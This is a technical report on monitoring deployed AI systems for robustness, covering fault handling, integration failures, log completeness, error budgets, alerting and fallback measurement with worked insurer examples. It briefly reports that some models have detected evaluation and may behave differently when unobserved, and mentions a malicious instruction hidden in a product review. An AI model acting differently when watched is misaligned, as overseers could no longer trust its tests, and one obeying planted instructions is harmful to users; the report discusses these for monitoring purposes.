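# Monitoring the robustness of AI systems in production: fault handling, integration failures and missing logs

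## What robustness monitoring is and what the three indicators show

Robustness monitoring means measuring whether an AI system in use keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. This is the job of the operator, who runs the system and may have built its model or bought access to another firm's. Engineers have monitored ordinary software for decades, mostly by tracking whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error message. AI systems need the same monitoring, but they can do well on all three measures and still give people wrong answers.

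Operators can draw on three indicators. Fault handling is what the system does when one of its parts goes wrong. Integration degradation is performance lost where the AI component connects to other systems, which can happen even when each part passes its own tests. Log completeness is the share of events the operator needed to record that reached the log with the required fields filled in. All three concern the whole system, not only the model, so the report describes the system's parts first.

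### The path of one request

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about orders, and a customer types "Where is my refund?" The message first reaches a gateway, a server at the edge of the shop's network that checks who the customer is, rejects traffic above a set limit and passes the request to a machine with spare capacity. Application code then assembles the prompt, the full text the model will receive, from the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question.

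The model's training data did not include the shop's current refund policy, so a retrieval step searches an index of the shop's documents and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. The request then goes to the model, which often runs on another firm's servers. The prompt still lacks the status of the order, so the model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments (here, a refund lookup and an order number). Application code runs the function, which queries the order database, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the answer, and the gateway sends it to the customer.

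Something can go wrong at every step, often without stopping the reply.

| Part | What might go wrong | What the customer might get |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | It sends the request to a wrongly configured server | A poorer answer at normal speed |
| Retrieval | The index still holds last year's refund policy | A fluent answer with the wrong deadline |
| Model | The provider switches to a new version | A reply the application code cannot read properly |
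| Tool call | Another team has renamed one of the function's arguments | An apology, or an invented status |
| Database | The copy in use lags an hour behind the original | A status that was true an hour ago |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a model, which is a function learned from data, and the much larger system of data sources, software, infrastructure and people that makes it useful. It sorts what an operator can monitor into five layers: data preparation, the model's processing, the planning and tool use around the model, the serving infrastructure, and the application in which people use the output.

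Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, traced severe incidents at Microsoft to infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers (14.1%) and operational mistakes (12.7%). None of these categories is the model itself, and even gibberish in the output could come from a faulty graphics processor. The incidents occurred at one large cloud provider between June 2020 and February 2024, so the exact shares may not apply to a shop's AI assistant today.

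### Robustness, faults and failures

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Saying only that "the assistant is robust" is too vague to check. A robustness claim is a statement that a named system will keep to a stated standard under stated conditions, a definition based on *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). For example, an operator can find out whether it is false that "the assistant gives the correct refund status in 99% of requests each month, including hours when the main model provider is down".

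The vocabulary for things going wrong is older than modern AI. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out definitions that separate three stages:

- A **failure** is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. (Engineers also use the word for an error message, which is something else.)
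- A **fault** is the cause of an error. It is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise.

In the shop, last year's refund policy is still in the search index. This fault is dormant until a customer asks about refunds. The retrieval step then puts the old passage into the prompt, and the system now contains an error. If the customer receives the wrong deadline, the service has failed. But the error doesn't always cause a failure. The retrieval step may also find the new policy and the model may use that one, or a check may catch the wrong date before the answer is sent. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system. For everyday counting, operators can use "fault" a little more loosely, for anything that goes wrong in a part of the system, and keep "failure" for cases where the system doesn't deliver what it should.

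A system in what the 2004 paper calls a degraded mode still offers part of what its users need. Systems often enter this mode through a fallback, the substitute path they take when the normal one fails. For example, a smaller second model may take over, or a human agent may reply the next morning. Whether degraded service counts as a failure depends on the standard in the robustness claim.

The definitions fit AI systems, but they only work if someone can say what correct service is. Avižienis and colleagues allow for a service that meets its specification and still fails because the specification described the function badly. This is common with free-text answers. A refund status is right or wrong, but a summary of a complaint can be adequate for one reader and useless to another, so an operator has to settle the standard before counting anything.

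A silent failure raises no error message or alert. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, attributes part of the problem to how common monitoring tools define success. These tools count a request as successful if the server replies within the time limit with HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for a request that went through, regardless of what text the reply contains.

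### Logs, metrics and traces

Operators learn about a running system mostly from logs, metrics and traces. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting these records, defines a log as a timestamped message that a component emits, and a metric as numeric data aggregated over a period, such as the error rate for the past hour. A trace records the path of a single request through all the services it touches. It consists of spans, each of which records the start, end and details of one piece of work.

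For the refund question, the trace would have one span for the whole request, and beneath it spans for the gateway, the index search, the first model call, the database query and the second model call. A metric might show that refund answers have been slower since noon. The trace can locate the delay in the index search, and a log message from the index may explain why it occurred. Logs alone are often not enough to diagnose a problem, because a message may not be linked to a particular request and often doesn't show where it came from. Standards for tracing the AI steps are still being developed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a model call that generates a response or requests a tool call, but marks it as in development.

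All these records can look healthy while the service is bad. The primer gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when the customer clicks on them.

### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

Developers now routinely evaluate AI systems before release. These evaluations are useful, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons why they are not enough. Most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs, so a system that passes a test once may fail it later. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not.

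Another, simpler reason is that the system changes after testing. Its data change, a supplier alters a service, and somebody updates the prompt.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes an integration failure. The company changed its coding tool to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the tool clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug involved the interaction between the tool's handling of context, the company's programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code in isolation), end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed it. Anthropic had already announced in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it would run quality evaluations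 continuously on production systems. That announcement came after an earlier run of bugs, in which evaluations had missed the degradation that users were reporting.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system over eight weeks and documented 22 incidents. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. In one incident an error page ended up in a cache, and the model turned it into a confident report of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The problems that lasted longest, up to 60 days, occurred between components, where no test ran.

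Wu included an incident only if every automated indicator looked normal for some period, so the tests' poor results in these figures are partly due to how incidents were selected. The study also covers only one system with one human operator, and nobody independent checked the classification. However, in a review of 15 incidents, the automated checks could block 87% from recurring, though they had prevented none beforehand.

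Monitoring can miss failures. At Microsoft, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI services being new, since almost half were still in development or preview, and partly to engineers using monitors adapted from other kinds of service. In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the service returned invalid output without an error.

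### What each indicator can show

**Fault handling** shows how the system copes with faults that occur. The basic measure is fault coverage, the share of faults that the system handles without a failure. If the shop's model provider drops out 40 times in a quarter and customers still get proper service 38 times, coverage for that fault is 95%. The figure includes only faults that happened and that somebody noticed, so the operator can learn little from it about new kinds of fault. It can also be high because many of the faults were easy to handle. A fallback can also hide a loss of function. In one of Wu's incidents, a component that could not find a file switched to an unfiltered mode and stayed there for five days because nobody read the log line that recorded the switch.

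**Integration degradation** shows losses that tests of individual parts miss. Suppose the shop's retrieval step finds the right passage for 95% of test questions, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right passage. If a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer, the system should answer about 90% of questions correctly (0.95 × 0.95). If a sample of live conversations shows 82%, the first place to look for the cause of the eight-point gap is the connections between the parts. For example, passages may be cut off to fit the prompt, or an order number may change format on its way to the database. But the gap does not show which connection is at fault, or whether any of them is, because real customers may simply ask harder questions than the ones in the test set.

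**Log completeness** shows how far an operator can trust the other two indicators. Suppose 1,000 faults occurred, the log holds 900 of them, and the system handled 880 of those. Coverage calculated from the log is 97.8%. True coverage is 88% if all 100 missing faults ended in failure, and 98% if the system handled them all. The lower figure deserves attention because a server that crashes can lose its last records, so the missing entries are unlikely to be a random sample. The operator also needs a count from a source other than the log to know that 100 faults are missing. A log can be complete even if the system answered every request wrongly, so completeness is not evidence of good service.

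None of the three indicators measures resistance to deliberate attack. Unlike outages and stale indexes, attacks are aimed at a system's weakest point, and the attacker may also try to keep them out of the logs. The shop's assistant could keep working through every provider outage for a year and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a product review. Evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under another, as Owotogbe and colleagues put it, so resistance to attack needs separate testing.

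### The state of practice

The NIST report is the broadest recent account of what practitioners find hard about all this. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and a large one with 157 attendees. About 200 outside experts took part in all. Alongside the workshops the staff reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result is six categories of monitoring:

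- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to the relevant rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

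Fault handling belongs mostly to operational monitoring, and integration degradation straddles the operational and functionality categories. Security has a category to itself.

Operational monitoring and compliance were among the less discussed categories in both the workshops and the papers. The only barrier Rao and colleagues list under operational monitoring is fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure. In the shop, the network team might hold the gateway's logs, an outside provider the model's and a third group the database's, each set with its own format and clock. Someone has to combine these logs before anyone can follow the refund question from end to end. Communication delays make this harder because no one can capture the state of every part at the same instant.

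The report collects practitioners' views and published remarks. It does not test any monitoring method or measure how often logs are incomplete. NIST made no recordings, so the quotations from attendees are near-verbatim notes. Operational monitoring drew few comments, possibly because older software practice already covers much of it or because the attendees worked on other things, but the counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

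There is little evidence elsewhere on whether the methods work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found none that covers a whole production system. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. An operator who adopts one of these tools will usually have to test on their own system whether it detects problems.

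## Deciding what the system must withstand and what to measure

Operators need to decide what a system must withstand before they can choose a monitoring tool or test one. The work has seven steps:

1. Write the robustness claim.
2. Map the dependencies, meaning every part and outside service the system needs.
3. List the faults to expect at each one.
4. Choose a measure for each fault and state its denominator.
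5. Record a baseline, the normal level of each measure.
6. Set the thresholds at which someone should act.
7. Name the people who act.

A fictional insurance company has a claims assistant that serves 1,000,000 requests a month. Policyholders ask it what their policy covers, which documents to send and the status of a claim. Each request passes through a gateway, a retrieval step that searches the policy documents, a model on another firm's servers and a database of policies and claims.

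### Writing the claim

The insurer might claim that "the assistant answers at least 99% of valid requests correctly in every 30-day period, including when a model provider has an outage". The 99% is a service-level objective, a target for a quantity measured over a period.

The insurer has to define the terms in the sentence above before anyone can count failures. "Valid" might exclude spam and any traffic above the gateway's limit. But if the gateway misclassifies a customer as a spammer, the exclusion removes a real failure from the count, so the insurer should track what it excludes. "Correctly" might mean that the answer agrees with the policy wording in force and with the claims database at that moment. The insurer also has to decide beforehand whether passing the customer to a human counts as correct. The conditions need defining too, because thousands of people may file claims on the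 day after a storm, and the sentence doesn't specify whether the 99% holds at three times the normal traffic.

In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an account of practice at Google, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) argue against aiming for 100% availability. Users can't tell a perfect service from one that is up 99.99% of the time, they argue, because users' own laptops and home networks fail more often than that. The argument works less well for wrong answers than for outages, since a customer who misses a deadline because the assistant gave a wrong answer won't blame their home network.

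### Mapping the dependencies

Treynor and colleagues define a critical dependency as one whose malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service. All four of the assistant's parts are critical. The gateway is available 99.95% of the time, retrieval 99.9%, the hosted model 99.5% and the policy database 99.9%. According to Google's *Availability Table*, 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month, while 99.5% allows 3.6 hours.

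Since every request needs all four parts, they are in series. If their outages are independent, the availability of the whole is the product:

0.9995 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9925, or 99.25%

Adding up the downtime gives almost the same result (0.05% + 0.1% + 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.75%), because short outages rarely overlap. The hosted model accounts for two-thirds of the total.

Now suppose the insurer signs up a second model provider, also available 99.5% of the time, and the assistant switches to it whenever the first is down. The two providers are in parallel, so the model step fails only when both are down. If their outages are independent, that happens 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, and the model step is available 99.9975% of the time. For the whole system:

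0.9995 × 0.999 × 0.999975 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9975, or 99.75%

Independence is a generous assumption. Both providers might rent servers from the same cloud company, or the insurer might reach both through one network connection. Suppose a fifth of each provider's outages have a cause that also brings down the other:

- Shared causes take out both providers for a fifth of 0.5%, which is 0.1% of the time.
- Each provider is down for another 0.4% of the time for reasons of its own. These outages coincide 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.0016% of the time.
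- Both are therefore down 0.1016% of the time, and the model step is available 99.8984% of the time.
- The whole system is available 0.9995 × 0.999 × 0.998984 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9965, or 99.65%, of the time.

Nearly all of the remaining model downtime comes from shared causes, so a third provider with the same weakness would hardly help. The insurer would do better to find out what the first two have in common. Treynor and colleagues make the same point about stored data. Three copies at 99.9% each would in theory give nine nines of availability, but failures are always correlated to some degree, so the real figure is far lower. They add that distance is not always a good sign of independence.

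Shared causes have the opposite effect on parts in series. If retrieval and the policy database use the same storage service and always go down together, they cause 0.1% downtime in total, not 0.2%. This is why Treynor and colleagues count each unique dependency once, however many parts rely on it.

Calculations like these are better for comparing designs than for predicting next month's availability. *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, treats their results as only rough order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because some dependencies have no stated availability. The calculations also assume that switching providers takes no time and that the second model's answers are as good as the first's.

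### What the error budget has to cover

An error budget is the number of failures that a service-level objective allows in a given period. With a 99% objective and 1,000,000 requests a month, the assistant may fail on 10,000 of them. If traffic is spread evenly over the month, unavailability alone uses about 7,500 of the 10,000 allowed failures in the one-provider design.

| Design | Availability | Failures from unavailability | Left for wrong answers |
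|---|---|---|---|
| One model provider | 99.25% | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Two, independent | 99.75% | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Two, a fifth of outages shared | 99.65% | 3,500 | 6,500 |

With one provider, the assistant can give only 2,500 wrong answers among the 992,500 requests it answers, or about one in 400. That is a very demanding standard for questions about insurance policies. Calculating this in advance lets the insurer add the second provider, improve the answers or lower the objective before the assistant has a bad month.

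Google's rule is that a critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. A 99% service therefore needs dependencies that are 99.9% available, and the hosted model is the only part of the assistant that falls short. Treynor and colleagues derive the rule by giving half of the service's error budget to its own bugs and dividing the other half among five to ten dependencies. An AI system's error budget must also cover wrong answers, so its operator may need more reliable dependencies than the rule suggests.

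### Listing the faults

Each dependency can be down, slow or wrong, and the list should cover all three. Published incident studies can help fill it in. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 high-severity incidents in large-scale language model services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Those classes would suit an insurer that runs its own model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) would also suit such an insurer. It examines 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traces the main reliability problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment, not to flaws in the models. Users can't report failures they don't notice, so the study probably underrepresents wrong answers.

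Treynor and colleagues suggest asking, for every dependency, whether the service can continue in a degraded mode without it, and whether the answer differs at start-up. They also distinguish failing open from failing closed. An exit door that normally needs a badge should fail open, unlocking in a power cut, while a bank vault should fail closed, staying locked if its badge reader loses contact with the database. The claims assistant should fail closed when it can't verify who is asking, so that it doesn't disclose somebody's claim to a stranger.

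The next step is to give each fault a measure and a denominator. Here are some of the insurer's entries:

| Part | Fault | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | It rejects genuine customers | Wrongful rejections | All requests that arrive, including rejected ones |
| Retrieval | The index holds old policy wording | Answers based on old wording | Answers that use a retrieved passage |
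| Hosted model | It is down or too slow | Calls with no usable reply in 20 seconds | All calls to the model, including retries |
| Hosted model | A new version formats tool calls differently | Tool calls the application cannot read | All tool calls the model outputs |
| Policy database | The copy in use lags behind | Lookups that return data over five minutes old | All lookups |

The choice of denominator can change the result a lot. One AWS formula for availability divides successful responses by valid requests. Operators often apply it to each period of one or five minutes, count periods without requests as 100% available, and average the results over the month. A quiet minute at night then has the same weight as a busy one, and an hour of downtime lowers the average by about 0.14 percentage points whenever it happens. But if the hour falls at midday and 4,000 customers write in, the insurer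 has failed 0.4% of the month's requests.

### Why "the server answered" is a poor measure of success

Suppose that the assistant answers 992,500 of 1,000,000 requests and that 2% of the answers are wrong. A dashboard that counts every reply with status code 200 as a success shows a success rate of 99.25%. But only 97.3% of customers got a correct answer, and the insurer has used its error budget almost three times over. There are four main substitutes, and none is good enough on its own.

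Task outcomes, such as whether the customer sent the right documents and whether the claim went through without a correction, are the closest measure of what the insurer wants to know. But the outcome may not be known for weeks, and a claims handler may have fixed the assistant's mistake by then. Software can check some outcomes immediately. If the assistant reports that a claim is "approved", a program can compare this with the database record from the same moment. The insurer should do this for every status answer, since the check takes few resources and is nearly exact.

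For questions about coverage, the best available standard is usually the judgment of a claims specialist who compares the answer with the policy. Human review is slow and expensive, so it covers only a sample, which must be large enough to show the differences that matter. Rao and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling human-driven monitoring among the barriers practitioners face. Specialists can also disagree, so the insurer should have two of them grade some of the same answers to find out how often they do.

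Automated grading, in which a second model judges each answer, can cover all the traffic within minutes. Its weakness is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose the grader catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. If 2,500 of the 992,500 answers are wrong, it flags 2,000 of those and about 9,900 correct answers. The false flags alone would use up almost the whole error budget. If the insurer knows both error rates, it can correct the total:

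true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the formula gives (1.2% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 0.25%, which is the true rate. But if the insurer believes the false-flag rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula gives about 0.13%, half the true rate. An automated grader is therefore much better at detecting a jump from 0.25% to 5% than at showing whether the assistant meets a strict objective.

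User corrections are the easiest signal to collect: customers rephrase the question, complain or ask for a human. Attendees at the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so survey ratings are not a fair sample. More importantly, customers can correct only the mistakes they recognize, and someone who asks about a deadline usually doesn't know the right date. The insurer can use corrections to find faults, but should not use them to estimate the failure rate.

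A team could reasonably check status answers exactly, grade the rest automatically and have specialists review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers. Naveed and colleagues recommend including the unflagged ones because they contain the failures the monitor missed, such as the 500 wrong answers that the grader above did not flag.

### What the November 2026 review found

An operator might choose measures by looking at what others use. The most recent broad survey of these measures is the review by Naveed and colleagues. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and got 7,186 results. Removing duplicates left 6,860, screening titles and abstracts left 314, and reading the full texts left 60. Following references and citations added 34, for a total of 94 sources. Of these, 37 are academic and 57 are "gray" literature, mostly the websites of monitoring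 tools (39) and preprints (16).

These sources most often monitor operational performance (such as speed, error rate and cost), drift in the inputs, safety and drift in the outputs. Drift is a change in the distribution of the data compared with an earlier period. Only two monitor concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct outputs. The literature therefore has much more on detecting change than on detecting whether the system is now wrong. If a storm brings the insurer thousands of questions about roofs, its inputs have drifted, but the system may still answer as well as before.

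The evidence that the monitoring works is thin. Of the 45 sources that present an approach or tool without a formal evaluation, 42 are gray literature. Another 24 report tests only on datasets or in controlled settings. The problem is worst for generative AI, where 46 of 50 sources are gray literature and 33 are tool websites. Vendors' adoption figures, such as Coralogix's claim that more than 4,000 teams use its monitoring product, don't measure how many failures a product misses.

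The counts also need some caution because they cover publications, not operators, and include so many tool websites that they partly reflect what vendors advertise. The reviewers did not grade the quality of their sources, and two of them each extracted data from half of the sources, so differences in judgment may remain. The review also excluded gray sources whose terms restrict research use. An earlier review by much the same team had a similar result. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) covered 136 studies, 100 of them formal publications, and found that model performance and drift received far more attention than responsible use. The popularity of a measure is a weak reason to adopt it, so the insurer should start from its own list of faults.

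### Baselines and thresholds

A baseline should cover enough time to include ordinary variation, such as quiet weekends and the end of the month. The insurer should store it with the versions of the model, prompt and document index that were running, so that anyone reading it later knows what the numbers describe. Rao and colleagues list performance baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice.

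Naveed and colleagues advise operators to set provisional thresholds from past data only if the data still fit the current model, operating conditions and season, and then to validate the thresholds on data from a later period. The insurer could set its thresholds using data from March and April, then count the false alarms they would have raised in May. It should review them whenever it changes the model, a prompt or a tool. A steady baseline is not evidence of quality, since an assistant that has misread one policy clause since launch can have a stable error rate.

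The threshold for the objective itself can come from the error budget. The burn rate is how fast a service uses its budget, relative to the rate that would use up the whole budget right at the end of the period. With a 99% objective over 30 days, a steady error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 1 and uses up the budget in 30 days. At 2%, the burn rate is 2 and the budget lasts 15 days.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to turning service-level objectives into alerts, recommends starting with alerts that fire when a service has used a certain share of its error budget within a certain time. Alerting whenever the error rate over a ten-minute window exceeds the objective could raise 144 alerts a day for a service that still meets its monthly target. The burn rate for each alert is the share of the budget multiplied by the length of the budget period and divided by the length of the alert window.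 For 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour, that is 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4.

| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Error rate for the assistant | Failures at even traffic | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 14.4% | 200 | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 6% | 500 | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | Open a ticket for a working day |

If the assistant goes down completely, the one-hour alert fires after about nine minutes. If an outdated document makes 2% of answers wrong and nothing else fails, neither page goes out, but the three-day alert opens a ticket after a day and a half. Google also recommends adding a second window, one-twelfth as long as the first, and alerting only while the burn rate is too high in both. The one-hour alert then stops about five minutes after the problem ends instead of an hour later.

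The method has limits that affect AI systems in particular. It requires failures to be counted promptly. If specialists take a week to review answers, the three-day alert cannot include what they find. The method can also fail at low targets. If the insurer set a separate objective of 90% for difficult coverage questions, even a total failure would have a burn rate of only 10, so the one-hour alert could never fire. When traffic is low, a few failures can trigger an alert. If 20 customers write in between three and four in the morning and three requests fail, the error rate is 15% and the alert wakes somebody up, although the failures used only 0.03% of the monthly budget. Google's suggestions for services with little traffic include artificial requests, longer windows and lower objectives. However, successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

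### Naming who acts

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked who can act on a finding, and Rao and colleagues record this as an open question. In the November 2026 review, 30 sources reported organizational and skill gaps, such as unclear responsibilities, but only 10 offered ways to address them.

The insurer might authorize the on-call engineer to switch model providers and make the document team responsible for removing outdated wording from the index. A claims manager should decide whether to contact customers who received wrong advice, since repairing the system doesn't help them. Someone must also have the authority to turn the assistant off at any hour.

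The objective determines how much of this can wait for a person. Treynor and colleagues consider a service with a 99.99% target, which has about 17 minutes to detect and recover from each outage. They allow two minutes for detection, five for the engineer to start investigating, and ten for the repair. They conclude that switching to a backup has to be automatic at that level, because the allowed downtime is probably used up by the time a human steps in. A 99% target allows 7.2 hours of downtime a month, so the insurer's engineer has time to make the switch by hand, though about 1,400 requests fail for every hour of delay.

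The insurer also needs a rule for when the budget runs out. At Google, the team freezes all changes except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the overrun, until the service has recovered some of its budget or a new month begins. The insurer can stop staff from editing prompts, but it can keep the same model version only if its contract with the provider allows it.

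## Measuring how well the system handles faults

The insurer has now signed up a second model provider. Its availability calculation assumed that the switch would be instant and the second provider's answers equally good. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The insurer can measure how long the switch takes and how the answers compare if its fault-handling mechanisms record the right data.

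### What happens between a fault and a reply

When a policyholder asks which documents to send after a burst pipe and the main model doesn't reply, the application code can't distinguish a slow model from one that is down. It needs a **timeout**, the longest time it will wait. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout to the response time that 99.9% of calls stay within. If the assistant makes a million model calls a month, this cuts off about 1,000 replies that would have arrived. The method suits database lookups better than model calls, because a model takes longer to write a longer answer. The insurer may need a longer timeout for explanations of coverage than for status answers.

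Very long timeouts can turn a small fault into a large one. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service has 1,000 worker threads that each handle one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second, and each normally takes a tenth of a second. If 5% of the requests hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hanging requests soon occupy all the threads, and about 80% of requests fail instead of 5%.

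After a timeout or an error message, the code can **retry** by sending the same request again. This works well for brief faults. Clients usually wait longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff) and add a random delay (jitter) so that they don't all retry at once. Retrying is risky when the request changes something. If the assistant times out while opening a claim, the claim may already exist, and retrying could create a duplicate. The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the client can attach an identifier to the request so that the server recognizes a repeat.

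A **circuit breaker** stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold, and typically lets a few through later to see whether the service has recovered. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the example of stopping traffic when more than 10% of requests fail. Customers don't have to wait for a failed service, but the breaker can block many requests that the service could have answered. Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers are difficult to test and can lengthen recovery. Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, and when none are left the client can retry only at a fixed rate.

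The next option is a **fallback**, such as the second model or a claims handler. Google warns that unused code paths often don't work, and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise the degraded mode. The insurer could similarly send a small share of ordinary questions to the second model every day.

If no path gives an answer the insurer can trust, the assistant should make a **safe stop**. It tells the customer it can't answer, leaves no action half finished and passes the conversation to a person. A safe stop may still count as a failure under the robustness claim, but it does much less harm than a wrong deadline.

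| Mechanism | What to record each time |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The limit, the time waited and whether a reply arrived afterwards |
| Retry | The attempt number, the reason, the layer that retried and an identifier shared by all attempts |
| Circuit breaker | Each opening and closing, the failures and total calls just before it, and the calls it blocked |
| Fallback | The path taken, the reason, the model version and the full answer |
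| Safe stop | The message shown, any unfinished action and the time a person took over |

### How retries multiply load

Retries add little load until several layers of a system make them at once. Google describes an overloaded database beneath a backend, a frontend and the code in the user's browser. If each of these three layers makes up to four attempts, a single click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Amazon Builders' Library gives a similar example in which five layers each try three times, multiplying the load by 243.

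This danger hardly shows in a normal month. Suppose each attempt to query the database fails with probability p, independently of the others, and every layer stops once an attempt succeeds. If the layers together allow at most n attempts, the average number of attempts per request is (1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p), or n when every attempt fails.

| Database attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer (n = 4) | Average attempts, three layers (n = 64) |
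|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

The two designs look the same until the database is close to collapse. The formula also leaves out the worst effect of the extra attempts, which is that they make more attempts fail. In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, the clients send those again a second later, and the server receives 10,200. The excess keeps growing, and the server may remain overloaded even after ordinary traffic falls to 9,000.

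Operators can prevent this by retrying at only one layer or by setting a retry budget. Google's example is a budget of 60 retries a minute for each running copy of a program, after which the program stops retrying failed requests. But it can be hard to know how many layers retry. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard mode of AWS's client libraries retries failed requests by default, within a quota. A developer who wraps such a library in a retry loop adds a second layer, perhaps without realizing it.

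A language model that calls tools can add another layer of retries, since it may call a tool again after an error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on tasks in which one tool call went wrong. Depending on the fault, the models then called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. They usually changed the arguments, so a filter that blocks only identical repeats would miss most of these calls.

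The insurer should therefore track attempts per original request at every dependency, using the shared identifier in the retry records. A rise from 1.1 to 2 is worth an alert, even if almost every customer still gets an answer.

### Fault coverage, fallback quality and recovery time

The main provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, so about 5,000 of the assistant's million monthly requests run into a model-call fault. According to the log, 4,600 of these (92%) reached a fallback, and the other 400 ended with the customer getting an error message. If the two providers failed independently, both would be down for only about 25 requests a month, so there is probably either a shared cause or a problem in the switching itself.

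Fault coverage is the share of faults that the system handles without a failure, and reaching a fallback is not enough to meet that definition. The insurer also needs the fallback quality, the share of fallback answers that meet the standard in the robustness claim. Claims specialists review a random sample of 200 of the 4,600 answers and find 30 wrong, so the quality is 85%. Multiplying the two gives the usable coverage:

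0.92 × 0.85 = 0.782, or about 78%

The system handled about 3,910 of the 5,000 faults. About 1,090 ended in failure, which is 11% of the monthly error budget of 10,000. Only 400 of those failures produced an error message. The other 690 or so were wrong answers that looked normal.

The 78% is an estimate because the specialists read only 200 answers. The standard error of the wrong-answer rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, which puts usable coverage between about 74% and 83%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 reviews in total.

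Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 200 answers as independent. Model faults come in bursts, and after a storm hundreds of customers may ask the fallback the same question and get the same wrong answer. If this clustering doubles the variance, the range becomes 72% to 85%. The insurer should check how many separate outages the sample covers. It should also have specialists grade the main model's answers to similar questions. If the main model gets 2% wrong, the switch to the fallback accounts for about 13 of the 15 points. If it gets 12% wrong, the questions are hard and a different fallback would help little.

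The choice of denominator can hide all of this. Suppose another 20,000 model calls failed once and succeeded on a retry. Counting them would raise coverage from 92% to 98.4%, although no customer would be better off. The insurer should report coverage separately for each type of fault and say whether the figures include faults fixed by a retry.

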